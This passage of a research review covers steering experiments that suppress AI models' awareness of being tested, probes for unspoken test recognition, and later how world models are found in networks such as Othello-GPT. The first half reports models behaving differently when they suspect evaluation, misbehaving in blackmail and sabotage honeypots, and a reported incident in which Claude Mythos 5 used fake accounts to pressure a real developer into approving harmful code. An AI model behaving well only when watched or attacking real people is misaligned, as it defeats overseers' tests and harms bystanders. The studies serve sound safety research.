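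A likely reason is that the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. They could find a direction for it by comparing two sentences that differ only in whether the assistant is in a test. The autoencoder's features covered neighbouring ideas, such as fiction, fantasy and machine-generated text, and each may capture only part of what the model represents about tests. The autoencoder was more useful earlier in the investigation, when it showed which concepts had grown stronger during training.

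Anthropic gave all the features the same length but let the lengths of the contrastive vectors vary, so the comparison does not show that the simple method is better at equal strength. In the auditor's conversations, one feature and one contrastive vector each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The results do show that a pair of sentences can be enough, which is useful because a pair takes almost no effort to produce.

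### Did steering reveal the behaviour or cause it?

Google DeepMind's team writes that the steering revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%, and that Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately chosen the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic found no evidence of strategic deception. It concludes only that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, and suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

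Steering might also have created the bad behaviour. To check, the researchers subtracted ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced talk of tests less than subtracting the chosen features did, and it produced no misaligned actions. That is good evidence that the chosen features did more than disturb the network. The evidence is weaker for the contrastive vectors, because the random features did not match their lengths. If Google DeepMind's team is right that a contrastive vector worked best, the 8–9% figure lacks its most important control, a random feature of the same length as that vector.

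Google DeepMind's team points out that a vector for evaluation awareness might also include concepts related to misalignment, so steering with it could induce behaviour that the model would never otherwise show. The team doubts that this happened here. Anthropic's contrastive sentences do not mention good or bad conduct, which makes this problem less likely. It is a greater concern with the feature for fake or suspicious content, which also makes words like "fraud" more likely. Subtracting that feature might make a model less wary of wrongdoing in general, including in situations it takes to be real. Researchers could check this by steering the model in plainly real situations and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse there too.

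The researchers excluded garbled answers, but steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning while leaving its writing fluent. The steered model deleted the files without first discussing the deletion. Anthropic notes that this is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves in such scenarios, and that it may mean steering had weakened the model's reasoning. To test for this, researchers can give the steered model ordinary problems of similar difficulty. They can also steer at the same strength with a contrast unrelated to tests, such as two sentences about the weather.

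One of Anthropic's experiments avoids these problems because it involved no steering. The team collected ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the features for fake and fictional content were slightly better than chance at predicting which ones were misaligned. This is only a correlation, and scenarios that look more artificial might be less tempting for other reasons.

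The 8–9% rate is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. It is the highest of 14 results, and the scenarios were designed to tempt the model. For 8 cases in 100, a standard 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%. That range includes Sonnet 4's 11%, so we cannot conclude from the honeypots alone that the steered model was safer than Sonnet 4. The sabotage scenarios are better evidence of improvement, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of them and the steered Sonnet 4.5 in only a few per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved in tests it could not have told apart from real use.

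### Models whose behaviour outside tests is known

Nobody knew how Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if it had believed the honeypots were real, so nobody could tell whether steering had reproduced that behaviour. Researchers can check steering on a model organism, because they train it to behave in a known way in deployment. Tim Hua and colleagues did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises. They trained a model to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a program expects, to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. When the researchers steered it to act as if it were deployed, it used fewer type hints.

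This is a strong control for two of the rival explanations. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so a vector that actually encoded misalignment would not remove them. The researchers also knew how the model should behave outside a test, so they could compare the steered model's behaviour with that. But they had deliberately trained the model to link type hints with tests. A natural tendency to be more careful in tests may be more complicated and harder to remove.

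*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to get closer to how a model would naturally recognise a test. It doesn't teach the model a particular trigger, so the model has to infer from the prompt whether it is being tested. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents about a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the model's talk about tests but kept the sign. The table shows how often the model used it.

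| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered towards deployment | Told it is not in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with real users (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |

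Steering almost eliminated the sign where it was already uncommon, but did much less where the format of the question made the test obvious. The researchers had also chosen the steering strength partly on other WildChat conversations, so the result in the first row may overstate the effect. A steered model that behaves well may therefore still recognise the test. This makes the financial crimes scenarios, where steering Sonnet 4.5 produced no bad behaviour, less reassuring.

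Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation worked far better than steering. Telling it that it was in deployment had little effect, and the sign still appeared in 98.3% of its answers to MMLU. The researchers point out that a developer can evaluate a model while it is deployed, so being in deployment does not rule out being in an evaluation. Testers who build a steering vector from contrasting sentences face the same problem, and may get a different result if they contrast a test with "deployment" instead of with "no test". Telling a model that it is not in a test is less promising outside this experiment. A model trained to react to its beliefs about tests has no reason to doubt the statement, but a suspicious model might.

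Testers would like to use the activations to check whether steering has removed the recognition. The researchers tried to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear, using probes, activation oracles and a relative of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. The best median scores across four sets of prompts were 0.72 for the Jacobian lens, 0.66 for probes and 0.63 for oracles, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These were the best of many variants, so a tester who had to pick one in advance would probably do worse. The direction that steered the model most effectively scored only 0.49 as a probe, so a direction that works well for steering can be useless for checking whether the model recognises a test.

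### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

A model can mention tests less often than its predecessor while being better at recognising them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Unprompted remarks about being in an evaluation fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but when UK AISI asked the models afterwards, the share of evaluations they identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. However, the question itself may lead a model to connect clues that it had not connected while answering.

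Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words. In one well-known test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

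Since such descriptions are often wrong in detail, the team measured how often they appeared across many transcripts. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader read the descriptions. If any of the 50 referred to a test, the whole transcript counted as aware. Under this rule, if just one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), so the team needed a baseline from real use. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

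In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach reports that the model's measured awareness of being tested was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

To check that the measurement tracked something real, the team tried to change the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measurement in the expected direction on all six evaluations. This check is partly circular, because the tool may only have described a concept that the researchers had just added. As a better check, the team had Claude rewrite test questions to look more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness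 fell or stayed the same on all eleven rewritten evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

The percentages mean little on their own, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurement only to compare evaluations or conditions. On the blackmail test, the measurement was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a mention did not express awareness.

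This audit found unspoken awareness of being tested, but that awareness matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Recognising a chemistry benchmark is unlikely to change a model's answers. For tests of alignment, researchers have to combine the measurement of awareness with an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5, or compare the model's behaviour on the original and the more realistic prompts.

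### Awareness in the models of late 2026

Evaluation awareness had already made some tests unusable in 2025. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often recognised them as tests, and Anthropic expected that it had done so without saying so in the remaining cases. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

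Anthropic used a model with interpretability tools to review transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected evaluation awareness to a particular choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to the OpenAI system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

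The 43% does not show whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the system card for leaving this out. The connections the judge drew between awareness and choices may also be unreliable, because when Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted, the output of such tools almost never gave the cause.

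UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports an even higher figure from its tests, in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it. A careful model might also raise the question in real use, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the same measurement on ordinary traffic.

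At that level, testers can't just discard the aware runs, because only about four out of 100 would remain. If all four were clean, the true misbehaviour rate could still be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. More runs would narrow the range, but the remaining cases would probably still be unusual ones, such as scenarios too simple to raise suspicion.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the July 2026 incident at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had no part in the security evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving harmful code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned,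 with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so its stated belief in a simulation does not fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

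Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of the evaluation. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on the newer models, using random vectors that match the length of every steering vector. They would also need to show that the steered models no longer recognised the test, which none of the tools tried on the Qwen model could do reliably.

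## How can a world model be found inside a network?

A world model covers much more than a single fact about a model's surroundings, such as whether a conversation is a test. People who want to extract a world model from a network first need evidence that the network has one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. Engineers might train a probe to read the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's activations. Even if the probe succeeded, the network might not use that position to steer. A network that did use it might still not represent where the robot would be after driving forward for a second.

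These are separate claims, although researchers often make all of them with the words "world model". Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the state of the environment | A simple probe works on new data, and works much better than the same probe on the raw input or an untrained network | The probe finds the robot on the floor plan |
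| The network uses this representation | Editing it changes the output in the way the edited state would require | After an edit that puts the robot next to a wall, the network turns the wheels |
| The network represents how states change | Its predictions match what different actions would lead to, including actions not taken | It has one predicted position for driving forward and another for turning left |

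*MetaOthello* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers usually use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, the term means a model that predicts what happens next.

The robot comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, who give the first two claims a precise form. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the camera image and f₁ the part of the network up to the layer under study. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position. The layer contains a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear probe, satisfies

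g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

at least approximately. They add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read φ(w) straight from the input. It counts as "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output, because otherwise the task itself forces the network to have it.

The first condition requires more than a linear representation. Other researchers have found linear representations of places and dates inside language models, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore want more evidence before anyone says that the models learned these representations. Their definition also excludes systems that only perform well, such as a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a long lookup table. They see no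 point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. They leave the third claim, about the effects of actions, to later work.

### A network that saw only moves

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a board game played on an 8×8 grid. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs far across the board, so a list of past moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

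Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data didn't describe the board, the rules or even which squares are neighbours. The network learned to predict the next move, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data all games with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games.

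They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer of their own, got the error down to 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of nonlinear probe had an error rate of at least 25.4%, so most of the probes' success depended on what the network had learned.

A further doubt about nonlinear probes is that they may compute part of the world model themselves. Neel Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* gives the extreme case, in which the "probe" is a powerful model that extracts the list of moves from the activations and then uses it to work out the state of the board. This probe would succeed even if the network had no representation of the board.

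To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed one square inside it. Let x be an activation, p(x) the probe's reading and B′ the board with one disc flipped. They repeatedly adjusted the activation by

x ← x − η ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′ and η is the step size. In other words, they nudged the activation until the probe read the new board. Changing one layer was not enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc using information from earlier moves. The best results came from editing five layers in turn.

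If the edited board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the list also displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the network misplaced one move in about 17 cases. On another 1,000 boards, which no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned to play on those boards by seeing examples of them. These results are strong evidence for the second claim because the researchers predicted which moves would become legal, not just that something would change.

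### How the wrong labels hid a simple code

The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. The paper used the same network but labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white.

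| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between labelling discs "mine" or "theirs" and labelling them black or white, but a linear probe cannot. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A nonlinear probe can compute this product, but a linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. When black is about to move, m = 1 means a black disc, and one move later it means a white one. These cases cancel when averaged over a whole game, so a linear probe cannot use the direction for "mine"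 to determine colour.

The size of the original error fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the data hold a disc, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong about 26% of the time. The original linear probes did only a little better, with an error rate of 20.4%.

The relative code also suits the task. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated as "trap your discs between mine". With black and white labels, the network would need two versions of the rule.

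With the right directions, editing became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding one vector to the activation at each layer, without repeated search. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. They also erased a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which gave 0.02 errors.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a stricter baseline, which predicts the board from who placed each disc and ignores all flips. This baseline gets much of the board right, so a high probe score alone does not show that the network computed the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99 and achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

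A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing, because the researcher may have described the right information in terms the model doesn't use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model's variables need not be the ones people expect. In Othello, the alternative was easy to test once somebody had thought of it. In a language model, a researcher looking for "the user is lying" might miss a representation of "this statement conflicts with an earlier one" that serves the same purpose. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but a 2024 attempt to find the board with them recovered only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello network.

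### Does Othello-GPT represent how the board changes?

A network could represent each position without representing how a move turns one position into the next. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could identify which discs the latest move had flipped, scoring 97 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed flips and false alarms. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. The average error was 0.49 with the edit and 1.69 without it. So the network represents and uses the difference between two successive boards. This is less than predicting the result of a move the player might make, because the difference comes from a move already made.

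The network also has to combine many moves at once, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, too many to replay one per layer. From about the middle of the game, its legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the complete board was, so it doesn't always compute the whole board first. Editing the board inside the network still changed its moves late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average. The network therefore seems to combine the board with shortcuts, which is one sign that its world model is incomplete.

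Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether Othello-GPT also represents the rules. They sorted illegal moves into moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish the three types of violation.

The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next,

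dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖,

where zₜ is the activation after move t, and adjusts for the distance that is normal at that stage of a legal game. The detector flags a move if the steps become unusually short from that point on. Its chance of ranking a random illegal move above a random legal one was about 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. It did better for moves that trapped nothing (0.76) than for moves on occupied squares (0.60). Measuring the steps in the features of the best of eight sparse autoencoders raised the overall figure to about 0.75.

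These results are only indirect evidence for the third claim. The network learned to predict something close to legality, so a signal for legality is less surprising than a signal for the board, which never appears in the output. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether pushing the activations towards "illegal" changes what the network does. They cite better evidence from earlier work on the flipping rule. Jennifer Lin and others found a neuron that fires after a move that traps discs and then updates the network's representation of the board.

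The Othello results have also become part of a debate about whether language models understand the world. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited them as support for the view that large language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT uses a representation of its small world, but distinguishes this from the ability to form new representations. The experiments don't show that the trained network could work out the board under rules it wasn't trained on.

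### From random Othello to chess and video games

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which encouraged learning the rules but not strategy. The same network did worse when trained on about 110,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on real games of chess, which is a harder game. Later reviews count this model among those with an internal board state that can be read and edited.

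In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined IRIS and DIAMOND, networks built to be world models. They learn to simulate Atari video games so that an agent can practise inside the simulation. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, read the true positions of objects from the game's memory, and trained probes at every layer to predict them.

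The table gives the best score at any layer for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear probe | IRIS, nonlinear probe | DIAMOND, linear probe | DIAMOND, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
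| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score are the least informative, because a linear probe can read both from the raw pixels. By the test of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, neither counts as learned. The ball is better evidence, although the pixel probe's result, far below zero, suggests that it overfitted and that a better probe might have found more. In Pong, where the picture is simpler, linear probes tracked the ball much more accurately, scoring 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

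Most of the information the probes found in IRIS was already present before the transformer made any predictions. Probes of the component that compresses each frame scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes of the transformer's layers scored only 0.02 higher. Zhang suggests that the compressor represents where objects are and the transformer models how they move. The probes could not test this because they were applied to one frame at a time and measured only positions. A network also needs the ball's direction to predict the next frame of Breakout.

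The causal test is weaker than the one on Othello-GPT. Zhang pushed the activations at one layer of IRIS along each probe's direction and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. Stronger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. But Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, and measured only how much the predictions changed, not how they changed. A test like the one on Othello-GPT would shift the network's representation of the ball's position to the left and check whether the ball appears further left in the next predicted frame. Zhang reports the causal test only for IRIS on Breakout, so the second claim remains open for DIAMOND and for Pong.

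### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

All of these methods start from activations and need some idea of what to look for. A second route starts from what an agent does, though networks that behave identically can store what they know in different forms. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task* (Bhalla, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 475 small networks trained to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. With six numbers, nearly all networks above a modest size sorted perfectly. But as the networks grew further, their attention weights reflected the true order of the numbers more faithfully, matching it for up to 87% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

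An agent's behaviour can still reveal the content of its world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine an approximate model of its environment. The paper uses "world model" in the stricter sense of an estimate of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the result applies to an agent, the third claim follows from the agent's competence, whatever its architecture or training.

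The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can see the current state, that the probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

The agent must also be able to pursue goals made of several steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence, and a goal may offer alternatives. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect, and one with δ = 0.5 is at least half as successful as a perfect one. The theorem says that its choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

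|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from a series of bets. Suppose someone wants to know how often the vacuum cleaner gets stuck when it drives onto a rug. One trial consists of going to the edge of the rug, driving forward and seeing what happens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways, with its first action deciding between them. If it first drives forward, it must get stuck at most k times in the next N trials. If it first turns left, it must get stuck more than k times.
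2. Record only the first action. The robot never has to run the trials.
3. Start with a low k and raise it until the robot first chooses "at most k". Call this value k*.
4. Estimate the probability as (k* − ½)/N, and repeat for other states, actions and outcomes.

Suppose an agent must bet on whether an event with a true probability of 0.3 will happen more than k times in N = 100 trials, or at most k times. At k = 29, "more than 29" wins 53.8% of the time, so a perfect agent chooses it. At k = 30, "at most 30" wins 54.9% of the time, so the agent switches. The switch between 29 and 30 gives an estimate of 0.295 for the probability. This method works because a competent agent has to choose the likelier bet, and the two bets are about equally likely to win when k is near the average number of successes.

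A weaker agent can choose the worse bet only when the two have similar chances of winning. An agent with δ = 0.5 must take a bet that is at least half as likely to win as the alternative. At k = 27, "at most 27" wins 29.6% of the time and "more than 27" wins 70.4%, so the agent must choose "more than 27". At k = 32, "at most 32" wins 71.1% of the time and "more than 32" wins 28.9%, so it must choose "at most 32". It therefore switches somewhere from 28 to 32, and the estimate falls between 0.275 and 0.315. The general formula gives a looser bound. A bet on N trials is a goal of depth 2N + 1, so 100 trials need depth 201, and the formula then guarantees an error of at most about 0.065 for this agent.

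Richens and colleagues contrast their result with an older theorem by Conant and Ashby. That theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator acts deterministically, though people often summarise it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A controller that does the same thing in every state also acts deterministically, but it contains no useful information about the system.

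### What the theorem does not cover

An agent that cares only about the next moment does not need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is equally good there, so an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from an optimal agent's choices. An agent needs a model once it has to weigh outcomes over several steps.

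Even a capable agent may know little about rare events. If the robot breaks a vase once in 1,000 trips, the formula allows an error of about 0.003 for a perfect agent with N = 100, three times the true probability. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agent has learned that the danger exists. This is a serious gap for safety, because rare, harmful outcomes are often what people most want to find in an agent's world model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes the related point that agents may need an accurate model only of the transitions that determine whether a task succeeds.

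The theorem shows that anyone with enough access to the agent's choices could reconstruct the probabilities. It does not show that the agent plans with the model, or where in the network the information is. The standard version assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so it recovers that environment and not any mistaken beliefs the agent has about it. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent merely acts consistently with its own beliefs, and the same procedure then recovers those beliefs, including mistaken ones. This variant would be more useful to an auditor, but it assumes, rather than proves, that the agent has a world model.

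The experiment tested the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using a simplified set of bets and agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked well on average. For the agents with the most experience, the mean error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because deeper goals could not extract what the agents had not learned. An error of 0.155 is large here, since an action had at most five possible outcomes, with an average probability of 0.2 or more.

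These agents chose their actions using an explicit model they had built from experience. The procedure did not have access to this model, so the experiment is a fair test of whether an agent's choices reveal its model. But it provides no evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model would have one. For that, readers have to rely on the proof, which requires a level of competence that none of the tested agents reached.

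*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by letting the agent choose at random and see only part of the environment's state. An agent that chooses at random must have δ below 0.5, and its choices give a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle goals with two alternatives, not the vast number of sequences covered by "at most 30 times in 100".

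The procedure is still hard to apply in practice, because no one can list the states of the world that a language model acts in, and bets about 100 repetitions of the same situation make little sense for most real tasks. It needs no access to activations, which helps outside auditors, but it therefore depends on the model choosing honestly. A model that recognises the bets as a test might choose differently.

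### Reading it from an agent's values

Many agents compute more than a choice. For each state, action and goal, they estimate the total reward they can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use these estimates, called Q-values, to recover the agent's model of its environment. They rely on an equation that links the value of an action to the states it may lead to:

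Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, r is the reward for reaching s′ under goal g, V is the value of being there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Training normally uses experience of the environment to find Q. Letcher and colleagues take Q, r and V from a finished agent and solve for P, in a method they call P-learning.

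An agent's values for one goal may not be enough to recover its world model. Suppose an action in a maze might lead to room A or room B, both three steps from the exit. The agent's values for reaching the exit are the same either way, so they cannot show which room it expects. A second goal, two steps from A and five from B, can separate the two cases. With γ = 0.9, being in A is worth 0.9² = 0.81 for this goal and being in B is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the agent's values imply that the action leads to a position worth 0.70 on average, the agent must expect each room about half the time. Each further goal adds another equation that helps determine what the agent expects.

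In a small maze of four rooms, a single goal was enough when actions always had the same result. Four goals were enough when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could also teleport. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent trained on only four goals, all about position, but the extracted model also predicted the arm's speed accurately. New controllers trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at reaching chosen speeds, a task the original agent had never trained on.

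The extracted model predicted the results of actions well enough to support a new skill, which is good evidence for the third claim. But the result depended on having the agent's values and knowing the reward for every goal, and a chatbot usually has no such set of values to read. Also, when there are too few goals to determine the answer, P-learning fills the gaps partly from its initial guess, so some of what it returns may not come from the agent.

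## How can an extracted world model be checked for errors and gaps?

A world model extracted from a network can contain errors, such as a street that leads to the wrong place, and gaps, such as a missing street. Networks trained on routes through Manhattan are useful for studying both because researchers can compare what the networks learned with the real street map. One team concluded that the map in one of these networks was incoherent, while another team found an accurate map in the same network that the network sometimes fails to use properly.

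### Learning Manhattan from directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks built like language models to predict the next turn of a taxi ride. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-east, east". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets connecting them. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks.

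All three networks did very well by the usual measures. The next turn they ranked as most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe on the last layer correctly identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

A network can make legal moves with little information about the current position. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Small error rates also add up. If a network that generates driving directions makes one illegal turn in 1,000, about 10% of its 100-turn routes will contain an illegal turn.

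### Testing the map through the network's outputs

Two states of the world may allow the same next move and differ only several moves later, so Vafa and colleagues compared whole continuations. In their setting, a state consists of an intersection and a destination. Let L(s) be the set of continuations after route s in which the network gives every turn a probability above 1%.

The compression test takes two routes that end in the same state. The network should accept the same continuations after both, because how the taxi got there should make no difference. The distinction test takes routes that end in different states and looks at the continuations that the network accepts after one but not the other. Precision is the share of these differences that exist on the real map, and recall is the share of the real differences that the test finds in the network. The detour test replaces some of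 the network's turns with other legal turns and checks whether it still completes a valid route.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% random detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
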